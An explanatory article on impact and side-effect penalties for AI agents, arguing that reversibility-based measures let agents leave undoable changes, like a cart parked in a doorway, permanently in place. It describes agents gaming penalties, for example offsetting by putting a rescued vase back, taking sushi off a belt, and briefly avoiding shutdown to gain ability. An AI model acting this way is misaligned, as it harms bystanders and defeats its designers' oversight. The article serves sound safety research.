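# Actions that can be undone but never are: reversibility in impact and side-effect penalties

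## Side effects, impact penalties and the actions they let through

An impact penalty is an amount designers subtract from an AI agent's reward to discourage the agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. AI safety researchers developed the best-known versions between about 2015 and 2020. Many of these penalties are small or zero for a change the agent could reverse, whether or not it ever does. A hospital robot that pushes a wheelchair out of its way, and could push it back in ten seconds, may receive no penalty for leaving it at the far end of the corridor permanently.

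### States, actions and rewards

The research belongs mostly to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns reward. A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment, including, for example, where a robot and a vase are and whether the vase is intact. An *action* takes the environment from one state to the next, and chance sometimes affects which state that is. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and its *reward* is a number it receives at every step.

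Training favours the policy that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 if it arrives in ten steps and about 0.37 if it arrives in a hundred.

Most of the experiments use *gridworlds*, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time. These are toy environments, but it is easy to see what the agent should have done in them.

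### The vase and the omelette

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on delivering the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short electrical sockets or damage walls. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that nobody can identify and penalise every such side effect in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so the robot can score higher by causing a major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on the task.

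The list of prohibitions also grows with the agent's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a designer who adds "don't kill anyone" to a goal, then has to add a clause against imprisoning people, and then another about happiness and perceived liberty. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, call this kind of explicit specification labour-intensive and brittle.

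This is why researchers want one general term that discourages side effects, meaning changes to the environment that the task did not require. The exception for required changes matters because some tasks can't be done without irreversible ones. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds to the vase example an agent whose task is to make an omelette. The robot could have walked round the vase with little delay, but the agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. A ban on all irreversible changes would stop the agent however much people wanted the omelette, so this line of work penalizes change instead of forbidding it.

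Penalising change can make sense even without knowing which changes are bad. People have already arranged most of the places they live and work in to suit themselves, so a change that nobody asked for is more likely to make things worse than better.

### Task reward minus a weighted deviation

Nearly all the proposals fit one formula. At each step t the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

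Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s. The state marked with a prime is the *baseline*, which the penalty compares with the current state. The function d measures how much the two states differ, and β is a weight.

Suppose that walking round the vase reduces the robot's reward by 2 points, that making an omelette earns 50, and that breaking either the vase or the eggs produces a total deviation of 1 over the whole task. With β = 10, the robot walks round the vase, because breaking it would save 2 points but incur a penalty of 10. The cook still breaks the eggs, for a net gain of 40 points. With β = 1, the robot breaks the vase, and with β = 60, the cook doesn't make the omelette.

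The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on the penalty's weight, μ. Armstrong and Levinstein wrote an early version of the formula as U = u − μR. They put an upper bound on the task utility u but none on the penalty R, so that a large enough impact would outweigh any success at the task. The usual way to set the weight is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this can fail because the useful range may be narrow, and a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps can go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

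### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the environment as it was when the agent began. It works well as long as only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent does an unrelated task. Once the customer eats, the world no longer matches the starting state and the penalty rises, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt. Two of the three deviation measures they tried with this baseline led the agent to do so. The third did not, but only because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did.

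The *inaction baseline* is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing. (Armstrong and Levinstein's variant is the world in which nobody managed to switch the agent on.) The customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, so there is no penalty to avoid. This baseline causes trouble when the task is to change what would otherwise happen. Suppose a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an agent that saves it keeps deviating from the baseline at every later step. The agent can avoid the continuing penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call it *offsetting* when an agent cancels an effect to lower its penalty, even if that effect was the purpose of the task.

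*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove that incentive. It compares the present state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in the last step only. Once the vase is safely on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent gains nothing by returning it to the belt.

A penalty that compares each state only with the result of doing nothing for the last step can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from the top of a tower, the vase will break on impact even if the agent does nothing during that step, so the comparison registers no damage. Designers therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which simulate what would follow from the current state and from the baseline state if the agent then did nothing, and compare the two futures.

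Rollouts can leave an agent with no reason to undo an action, even when undoing it would prevent harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the door opens, so the agent receives the penalty then, and the penalty is the same whether or not the agent later closes the door. One step later, the broken vase has become the default outcome, so the agent has no further reason to prevent it. The inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to go back and close the door, because in that baseline the door is still closed and the vase is whole.

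Krakovna has since said on the podcast AXRP that she no longer considers the stepwise baseline the right choice, though she hasn't settled on a replacement. Lindner and colleagues call for a new baseline that would encourage the agent to close the door and discourage it from putting the rescued vase back on the belt. They also note that "doing nothing" is a strange standard of safety for an agent driving a car on a highway.

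### Why reversibility looked like a good test of safety

The remaining choice is the deviation measure d, and reversibility was an obvious candidate. The idea came from *safe exploration*, the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without wrecking itself. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare it to a skier avoiding a slope that leads into a valley with no lift. Standard learning algorithms assumed that some policy leads from any state to any other, so that, informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allowed only exploration from which the agent, whenever it was recalled, could return home with at least a chosen probability.

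*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) states that reversible sequences of actions "are safe" because they can always be undone. Its agent simultaneously learns one policy that attempts the task and another that resets the environment afterwards. Before each step of the task, the reset policy's value function estimates how well a reset would go from there. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the reset policy takes over. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of resets that needed outside intervention by 78% without increasing the time to solve the task.

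Reversibility also appealed to designers of impact penalties because it seemed to require little knowledge of what people value. Whether a robot can return a box to its original position depends on physical facts about the box and the floor, which the robot can learn by pushing things around. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna described the wider hope as "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated, but a rule of thumb such as low impact might be easier to capture and might still rule out catastrophes.

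The other attraction was that permanent damage is usually worse than damage that can be undone. Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in their review, *Low-impact agency*, that high-impact actions intuitively tend to be irreversible. Turner and colleagues tie this to the designers' own mistakes. Suppose a badly specified reward leads a factory robot to break expensive equipment. The designers can correct the reward that afternoon, but the equipment stays broken. If the robot had kept its options open, it could still have pursued the corrected goal, and it would not have needed to know that goal in advance.

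Krakovna now thinks that an impact measure free of any human values probably cannot also be useful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant with a penalty based on the mass of its waste, which would favour a small quantity of something toxic over a larger quantity of something harmless. A penalty that checks only whether the agent can get back to where it started also ignores scale, so it treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire the same. This problem appeared in 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues. An agent rewarded for reversibility steered round a vase, but on boards where the task itself required an irreversible step, it caused as many side effects as an agent with no penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, the two main measures in the later literature, fix the problem of scale by considering many possible states or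 goals instead of one.

Reversibility is still used as a safety signal, now for software agents as well as robots. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) propose using it to decide when an agent should stop and ask a person. They worry that an action can be reversible in principle but still ruinous to reverse. A shopping agent may put an item in the cart without asking, since the item is easy to remove, but it may need approval for an order that it could reverse only through an expensive return.

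### An undo that nobody performs

Unlike an impact penalty, *Leave no Trace* makes the agent try to put things back, because Eysenbach and colleagues' training loop runs a reset policy after every attempt. More recent systems that act on reversibility also include a working undo, at least in some circumstances. The "Reversibility Shield" in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) hands control to a recovery policy when the estimated chance of getting back drops below a threshold, though above the threshold the agent carries on with its task. *Learning to Undo* (2025) pairs an estimate of reversibility with an explicit rollback step, and reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions across two benchmark environments. Tests that removed one component at a time showed that rollback was the critical one, and that one part of the estimate did harm when used without it. Two simple environments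 are thin evidence, but the results suggest that much of the safety came from carrying out the undo.

A reversibility penalty estimates whether an action can be undone but doesn't require the agent to undo it. Leike and colleagues suggested a "reversibility regularizer" for side effects and also built the field's standard test for them, a board on which the agent must push a box aside to reach its goal. A hidden score deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it. An agent that pushes the box to a recoverable square and walks on to the goal loses nothing, even though the box is still out of place when the episode ends.

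Scoring a change by whether it can be undone is sensible for a box on a board. It is also sensible in the conveyor-belt experiment, where Krakovna and colleagues write that under some versions of their penalty, lifting the vase off the belt "is reversible and thus is not penalized at all". The penalty is also zero for the wheelchair in the corridor, because some available policy would bring it back. But an agent that can undo a change may not do so. The robot follows the policy that its reward favours, and since the penalty is already zero, a trip back down the corridor would take time and earn nothing.

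## What it means to say that an action can be undone

Most definitions of reversibility depend on whether an agent could undo a change, and few depend on whether it will. A small example, which also illustrates the penalties, shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose a hospital robot is towing an empty cart that belongs in a storage bay ten moves out of its way. To shorten its route, the robot parks the cart in a doorway and drives on. It could clear the doorway in three moves, by hitching up the cart, pulling back and straightening out, and this would return both robot and cart to exactly where they were before. But each move slightly reduces the robot's reward, none of its present or future tasks leads through that doorway, and it gets no reward for keeping doorways clear, so clearing this one would always lower its total reward. For now, the example assumes that nobody else touches the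 cart, which sets aside the question of who decides whether to undo a change.

### The best policy and the policy the agent follows

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the *degree of reversibility* of an action a taken in state s as

$$\varphi(s,a)=\sup_{\pi}\;p_{\pi}\left(s\in\tau_{t+1:\infty}\mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right)$$

The symbol τ stands for the trajectory, the list of states the agent passes through, and its subscript restricts the list to states after the action. The p with subscript π is a probability under the policy π. "Sup" (supremum) is the highest value that any policy reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. The whole expression is therefore the probability that the agent ever returns to its old state after taking the action, if it then follows the policy best at getting back. The action is reversible if this probability is 1 and irreversible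 if it is 0.

φ can fall between 0 and 1 when the outcome depends on chance. If one cart in ten jams permanently when the robot pulls it, even the best policy clears the doorway only nine times in ten, so φ is 0.9.

Grinsztajn and colleagues also give a version with a deadline:

$$\varphi_K(s,a)=\sup_{\pi}\;p_{\pi}\left(s\in\tau_{t+1:t+K+1}\mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right)$$

The trajectory now stops K steps after the starting moment (the last index is excluded). These steps include the original action, so if the robot parks the cart and needs three moves to clear it, the parking counts as irreversible with K = 3 and fully reversible with K = 4. If the hitch catches on only 80% of attempts but the robot can keep trying, the degree of reversibility is 0.8 for K = 4, 0.96 for K = 5, and 1 with no deadline.

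Deadlines matter more when an action takes many steps to undo. Grinsztajn and colleagues give an example from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes round a warehouse. Pushing a box against a wall takes at least 17 moves to reverse in their example, because the player has to go round the box, push it back and then return to the starting square. With a limit of ten steps, that push counts as irreversible.

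Their other definition drops the supremum and fixes the policy:

$$\varphi_{\pi}(s,a)=p_{\pi}\left(s\in\tau_{t+1:\infty}\mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right)$$

This is *policy-dependent reversibility*, the probability that the old state returns if the agent goes on acting as π dictates. It too has a version with a limit of K steps. The relation between the definitions follows at once:

$$\varphi(s,a)=\sup_{\pi}\varphi_{\pi}(s,a)$$

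So the degree of reversibility is the largest policy-dependent value, and a particular policy's value can be anywhere from 0 to that maximum.

For the cart, one available policy is to turn round straight away and make the three clearing moves. Under that policy, the action's policy-dependent reversibility is 1, so φ is also 1. Under the policy that earns the robot the most reward, the same action's policy-dependent reversibility is 0, because the robot drives on and never comes back.

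The implication does hold in the other direction. If φ is 0, the value is 0 for every policy, and the damage is permanent whatever the agent does next. A low φ is therefore a sound warning. A high φ rules out only that the change is permanent for physical reasons, so the change may still turn out to be permanent.

Policy-dependent reversibility also changes as the agent learns. Early in training, a robot picks many of its moves at random. If it can get from any arrangement of the building to any other, a purely random robot will eventually clear the doorway by accident, so the probability of return is 1. Training then removes these accidental clearings, and the probability falls to 0, while φ stays at 1 throughout training.

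Grinsztajn and colleagues treat the policy-dependent version mainly as a step towards the other one. They say they are generally interested in whether an action is irreversible under any policy, and they want a learned estimator of reversibility not to depend on the habits of the agent that supplied its data. That makes sense for Sokoban, where the player can get stuck and be unable to finish the level. But someone who has to get through the doorway needs an estimate that accounts for the robot's habits, because those habits will keep the doorway blocked.

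### Reverse plans

Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, has its own definitions of reversibility. In *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) start from the intuition that an action is reversible if "there is a way to undo all the effects" it caused. They call a sequence of actions that undoes these effects a *reverse plan*, a notion that goes back to Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008).

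The formal versions differ in how much one reverse plan has to cover. Write a(s) for the state that results from taking action a in state s, and σ for a sequence of further actions. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, distinguish

$$\text{reversible:}\quad \forall s\ \exists \sigma:\ \sigma(a(s))=s$$

$$\text{uniformly reversible:}\quad \exists \sigma\ \forall s:\ \sigma(a(s))=s$$

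where s ranges over the states under consideration in which the action is possible. If those are all the states in which it is possible, the action is *universally* reversible too. The plain version allows a different reverse plan for each starting state, while the uniform version demands a single plan that works from all of them.

One example is a truck on one-way roads. Driving from A to B is uniformly reversible if roads lead from B to C and from C to A, because the same two drives always bring the truck back to A. If trucks may only enter empty locations, that plan fails whenever another truck is at C. Similarly, parking the cart is uniformly reversible if the corridor is always empty, because the robot can always hitch, pull and straighten. If beds sometimes stand in the corridor, the robot may have to pull left one day and right another, so parking is reversible but not uniformly reversible.

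The same distinction applies to actions with uncertain outcomes. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) calls an action *weakly* reversible if all its effects might be undone with luck, and *strongly* reversible if some policy guarantees a return to the earlier state. Suppose someone airs a room by opening the window, and the door opens too. Closing the window in a draught may break it, so the airing is only weakly reversible. In a variant where closing the door first makes the window safe to close, the airing is strongly reversible.

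"Strong" reversibility means that some policy would return the room to how it was if someone followed it, even if they had bad luck with the window. The room may still stay changed, because a person can air it and go home without following that policy.

Adding costs makes the test stricter, but it is still a test of whether a way back exists. Canonaco and colleagues say that the earlier theory tests for any way back, whereas they test for one within a budget. In their shopping example, most actions cost 1 and returning a delivered item costs 10. To get from a shipped order back to an item in the cart, the agent has to return the item, search for it and add it to the cart again, which costs 12 if everything goes well. The total has no upper limit if things go badly, because the item can sell out during each attempt and the agent then has to search again.

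In planning benchmarks, a guaranteed return often has no limit on how many moves it could take. Canonaco and colleagues certified a possible way back for 900 actions, and for 506 of them the guaranteed return they constructed had no such limit. Setting a limit would not solve the problem of the parked cart, because the cart could certainly be returned within three moves and would still be left where it is.

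Planning researchers use a narrower idea of safety when they recommend reversible actions. Faber and colleagues call such actions safe in the sense that they can't lead a planner into a dead end, from which its goal is unreachable. The robot with the cart is safe in this sense because its own route stays open, but it inconveniences whoever wants to use the door.

They also mention a use of reversibility that works against ever performing the undo. If a later part of a plan reverses an earlier action, a planner may be able to shorten the plan by deleting both. Parking the cart and then clearing the doorway is such a detour when the goal doesn't mention the door, so a planner that minimises moves would tend to leave it out.

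### Inverse actions in software agents

Work on AI agents that use software tools has revived these ideas, because such agents edit files, send messages and spend money. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes. *Idempotent* actions, in their usage, leave the outside world unchanged, as when the agent reads a file. An action is *reversible* if an inverse exists:

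$$\exists\, a^{-1}:\quad \mathrm{exec}(a^{-1})\circ \mathrm{exec}(a)\equiv \mathrm{id}$$

A *reversible* action has an inverse, and executing the action and then its inverse is the same as doing nothing (the identity, id). For example, deleting a file reverses creating it. A *compensable* action has no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable, such as a correction sent after a mistaken email. For an *irreversible* action, such as a settled payment, no compensation exists or it would take too much money or effort.

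Zhai and colleagues stress that the costs of revising a task depend on the action space and not on the algorithm, so even a better planner can't unsend an email. More importantly here, because the classes don't depend on the algorithm either, we can't learn from an action's class whether the algorithm will call its inverse.

The paper's system includes a component, the "Revision Absorber", that does make inverse or compensating calls. When a user changes the instructions partway through a task, it finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes or compensates for what followed, and replans from there. In tests with the language model DeepSeek-V3, results with this component scored 3.07 out of 5. A simpler version with the same tools and tool classes scored 2.78. It added the new instructions to the task and continued without making any inverse or compensating calls,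 and in a case study it left an outdated proposal in place.

Other definitions from 2026 specify who or what must be able to perform the undo:

- *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls a side effect reversible if the runtime, the software that executes the agent's actions, can restore the affected object from a recent snapshot without outside coordination.
- *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires that standard gestures can undo the effects completely, as with a ticked checkbox on a form that nobody has submitted.
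- Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, search for an inverse sequence before each tool call that would change something. They score the sequence by its weakest step, and block the call if the score is below 0.80.

Each of these is a statement about whether an action can be undone. Kang and colleagues call the inverse sequence "an auditable structural hypothesis" and acknowledge that it does not prove that recovery will succeed. A call that passes goes ahead, and the sequence remains on record, but the agent may never use it.

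*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives the strictest definition. It sorts actions into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). An action is R1, exactly restorable, only if it meets three requirements: a full record of the earlier state exists; the agent, or whoever it acts for, can already write that state back without anyone else's help; and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Having an undo command is not enough. In one of the paper's tests, the documented undo for a commit in the version-control system Git restored the files but lost the markers of a merge in progress.

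Few tools seem to meet that standard. The draft registry put 31 of 536 tools in R1. A later review of 150 tools, including all 31, put only two in R1. A single coauthor rated the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, so the exact figure means little, but the drop suggests that people readily call actions restorable when they don't have to list the conditions.

Even so, the suggested rule for an R1 action is that the agent may act and then notify someone. It needn't restore anything. (The cart would get stricter treatment, since Waghmare and Sufi put physical changes in R3, where the agent must ask first. It lands there because it is a physical object, whatever the chances that the robot will come back for it.)

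### Which state has to come back

Under the formulas from reinforcement learning and planning, undoing an action means returning to exactly the earlier state. This causes no problem on a small board, where a state lists only a few positions. But a complete description of a hospital would include the time on the clocks and the charge in the robot's battery, so even waiting for a second would be irreversible.

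Exact restoration can also be the wrong goal. Suppose the robot comes back for the cart after a week, and staff have meanwhile put a bed where the cart stood. Restoring the old state would mean removing the bed.

Waghmare and Sufi deliberately produced this problem in files and databases. An agent edited a file, and a second writer then changed another paragraph. Restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the old file but erased the second writer's work in all four variants of the test. Deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look just as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted a row that someone had since added to the table. A merge that removed only the agent's edit did better when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits touched the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

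So a usable definition has to say which differences from the old state are acceptable. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, argued that this requires knowing something about what people want. In his example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands at the near edge. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot's fastest route is straight through the pool, kicking the bucket into it on the way.

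Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on how one describes the bucket's contents. If only the rough quantity of water matters, the robot can easily undo the kick by refilling the bucket from the pool to the same level. If the exact balance of salts matters, restoring it takes a lot of difficult work. If the exact molecules matter, the kick is irreversible.

Each description fits some real situation. The bucket may hold ordinary water, water that someone has carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath the speaker's late husband took. The robot, the pool and the kick are the same in each case. Armstrong concludes that only human preferences distinguish the situations, so any measure of irreversibility or low impact must include at least some of those preferences.

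Armstrong added a note to the post to rule out having the robot simply walk round the bucket to be safe. Nearly every action is a large and irreversible loss under some conceivable goal, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. It has to be willing to kick the bucket when kicking is useful and nobody cares about the contents, and both conditions are value judgements.

Alexander Turner, who co-wrote *Conservative Agency*, objected in the comments that this was the wrong framing. His proposal, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises changes in *attainable utility*, the most reward the agent could collect for a given goal if it pursued that goal from now on. "AUP doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility," he wrote. Kicking the bucket into the pool would change the attainable utility of most goals, so a reasonably farsighted agent would go round it, and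 Turner saw no real risk in that. In his view, it matters that the agent doesn't take away people's power to get what they want, and tracking molecules is beside the point. Five weeks after Armstrong's piece, Turner posted *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), which rejects state-based measures.

Armstrong answered that going around the bucket is fine in this case, but that some tasks will require the equivalent of kicking it. He also pointed out that a randomly chosen set of goals may or may not include any that are sensitive to salt content. The robot may therefore protect a worthless bucket or kick a valuable one, depending on which goals the designer draws.

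Victoria Krakovna thought the talk of molecules was a distraction from Armstrong's main point, which she restated as a dilemma. If the designers of AUP use information about human preferences to choose the goals, Turner and Armstrong agree. If the designers don't use it, the penalty may be the same for a valuable bucket as for a worthless one. Turner called this a cogent summary but said a deeper disagreement remained about what an impact measure has to achieve.

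Krakovna also suggested two ways to supply the missing information. The designer could adjust the penalty's overall weight, setting it low if the robot were on its way to put out a fire at the far end of the pool. The designer could also add weight to particular states or goals to express how much the bucket matters in itself, and might infer those weights from how people have arranged the starting state. She did not think a measure had to be free of values, as long as it needed less information about them than learning human values in full would. Armstrong fully agreed, saying that a designer needs only part of people's preferences because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. Krakovna was still citing the bucket example in 2021, on AXRP.

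The best case for a value-free measure came from Michael Cohen, another commenter. He suggested that for most goals, a new bucket with the same salts is as good as the old one, even though its molecules are different. Kicking the bucket therefore lowers the attainable utility of a goal that needs the mixture by roughly the cost of replacing it. An expensive mixture would bring a larger penalty than a cheap one, and a mixture with few economic uses would bring a smaller penalty because its loss would affect fewer goals. If AUP works as intuition suggests, the measure would then match human judgement about which kick is worse, without any information about human preferences. Cohen said he was very unsure that AUP does work this way.

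This seems right for the industrial water, where the price of replacing the mixture is a fair guide to how much people would mind losing it. It fails for the bath water, because hardly any goal depends on that particular water and tap water would serve the others equally well. The penalty would therefore be close to zero for the one bucket whose owner could never replace it. Replacement cost can stand in for human preferences for many ordinary goods, but Armstrong's argument still holds for everything else.

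Donald Hobson proposed a definition based on physics. It compares states of the world only by measures that stay useful for prediction, such as the level of radiation in the atmosphere, and ignores details like the position of one atom. The robot has an hour to act and another hour in which it could reverse what it did. Its action counts as reversible if some action available in the second hour would bring those measures approximately back to where they would have been had it done nothing. Armstrong doubted that such measures would match what people regard as acceptably similar. Hobson also wrote, "The robot need not actually take the reverse action". Under his rule, the cart could stand in the doorway for good and still count as a reversible change, even though everyone in the hospital would agree on what clearing the doorway means.

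## How reachability and attainable-utility penalties price an undoable change

The main impact penalties penalize the parked cart lightly or not at all, because their formulas score a state by the best an agent could do from there.

### A way home in case of recall

An early version is a constraint instead of a penalty. Moldovan and Abbeel imagine a robot that explores under an outbound policy π_o until someone recalls it at a random time T. They call the outbound policy *δ-safe* if

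$$\exists\,\pi_r:\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{robot gets home from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\big]\ \ge\ \delta$$

Here S_T is the robot's state at the moment of recall, π_r is a return policy, and δ is a probability the designer chooses. The expectation averages over chance and the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings.

A single return policy has to work in every situation the robot believes possible. Suppose the robot knows that one of two paths leads back from some spot, but thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. Moldovan and Abbeel regard going there as unsafe because the robot wouldn't know which path to take, even though one certainly leads back. This is stricter than most definitions of reversibility, which require only that a path back exists, even if the robot doesn't know which one it is.

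The return policy appears only in the constraint. The algorithm first computes the best return policy, then finds the outbound policy that earns the most reward while meeting the constraint. The robot switches to the return policy only if someone recalls it. This makes sense for a helicopter that is running low on fuel, since its operator will want it back, but nobody will recall the hospital robot to the doorway, so it will never use its return policy.

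### The formulas

Krakovna and colleagues turn the existence of a way back into a number. They define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. The discount factor γ_r sets how much reachability falls with each step of delay. If the best policy takes exactly three steps, reachability is γ_r³, and if no policy ever gets there, it is 0. With γ_r = 1, delay stops mattering and the formula reduces to

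$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ P\left(N_\pi(x;y)<\infty\right)$$

This is the highest probability of ever reaching y from x. It equals the degree of reversibility φ when y is the state before an action and x is the state after it.

The simplest penalty built on reachability is *unreachability*, the difficulty of getting from the present state s to the baseline state s′:

$$d_{UR}(s;s')=1-R(s;s')$$

Relative reachability looks at every state in the environment, written x here, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

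$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

The maximum with 0 means that only losses count. A state that has become easier to reach adds nothing.

Attainable utility replaces states with goals. For each auxiliary reward function r in a set chosen by the designer, V_r(s) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from s:

$$V_r(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r(s_k)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\right]$$

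$$d_{AU}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\big|V_r(s')-V_r(s)\big|$$

The penalty uses the absolute value so that gains count as well as losses, partly because an agent that gains ability, for instance by avoiding shutdown, may be harder to correct. Krakovna and colleagues point out that relative reachability and attainable utility are closely related. If each auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state, attainable utility becomes reachability.

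In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues write the AUP penalty for an action instead of a state:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

R is the task reward, λ is the penalty's weight, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q_i(s,a) is the attainable utility for goal i if the agent takes action a and then follows the best policy for that goal. The denominator keeps the penalty on the same scale regardless of the auxiliary rewards' units.

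Each of these formulas contains a maximum over policies, which in the last one is inside Q_i. With 30 auxiliary goals, each goal has its own maximising policy, and the agent need not follow any of them. It follows whichever policy earns the most R_AUP.

### What the parked cart costs

To keep the arithmetic simple, we count only the cart's position and take the clear doorway as the baseline. The robot has just parked and could clear the doorway in three moves.

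With γ_r = 1, the clear doorway is fully reachable, so unreachability is 0. With γ_r = 0.99, unreachability is 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03. Relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over all positions, can't be any higher. The robot can get the cart to any other position by clearing the doorway first, so no position loses more than about 0.03 of its reachability.

For attainable utility, we can use a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the doorway is clear, with a discount factor of 0.99. While the doorway is clear, the attainable utility is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Once the cart is in the way, the best policy gets no reward for three steps and then 1 per step forever, so the attainable utility falls to 0.99³ × 100, or about 97.03, a loss of 2.97.

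| Measure | Robot can clear the doorway in three moves | Cart has jammed for good |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, γ_r = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachability, γ_r = 0.99 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Loss of attainable utility, γ = 0.99 | 2.97 | 100 |

A robot that chooses to leave the cart there gets the penalties in the middle column, but the people who need the door face the outcome in the right column, because the robot's policy gets no reward under a goal that rewards a clear doorway.

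The AUP formula leads to the same conclusion. With this one auxiliary goal and λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the penalty for parking the cart is about 0.02, in an environment where finishing the task might earn 1. If Q_i used the robot's real policy after the first action, the penalty would be about 0.66.

A better choice of auxiliary goals would not help. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a limit that holds for every goal with rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent can surely get from s to s′ in k₁ steps and back in k₂ steps, then

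$$\left|V_r(s)-V_r(s')\right|\ \le\ \frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof uses the fact that an agent in s can reach s′ in k₁ steps, earning nothing on the way in the worst case, and then act optimally from there. So V_r(s) is at least γ^{k₁} times V_r(s′). V_r(s′) is itself at most 1/(1 − γ). The same argument works in the other direction.

For three steps and γ = 0.99 the limit is 2.97, so no such goal could produce a larger loss than the doorway goal does. A larger λ would raise the penalty for the cart, but it would raise the penalty for everything else the robot does by the same factor. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli present the limit as a strength of the method, which "only lightly penalizes easily reversible actions".

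The robot needs three moves only while it is beside the cart. From fifty moves further away it would need 53, and discounted unreachability would be 0.41. A discounted measure therefore rises as the robot drives off, but at any given distance it is the same whether the robot will pass the doorway again in a minute or never come back.

### Paying once or paying at every step

The robot's total penalty depends on the baseline. Suppose the robot works close to the cart for the rest of the day, so clearing the doorway would always take three moves.

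Under the inaction baseline, the robot never parked the cart, so the doorway is still clear. The robot therefore incurs the discounted penalty of 0.03 at every step while the cart blocks the doorway. Multiplied by the penalty's weight β, these penalties total about 30β over 1,000 steps, or about 3β as valued at the moment of parking if the robot discounts its own future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. Clearing the doorway stops the penalties, so the robot will do it if it loses less by making the three moves than it would from the remaining penalties. With γ_r = 1, the penalty is zero at every step, so clearing the doorway saves nothing.

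With the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot receives a penalty when it parks the cart in the doorway. One step later, doing nothing would leave the cart there, so the baseline includes the parked cart and the robot receives no further penalty for it.

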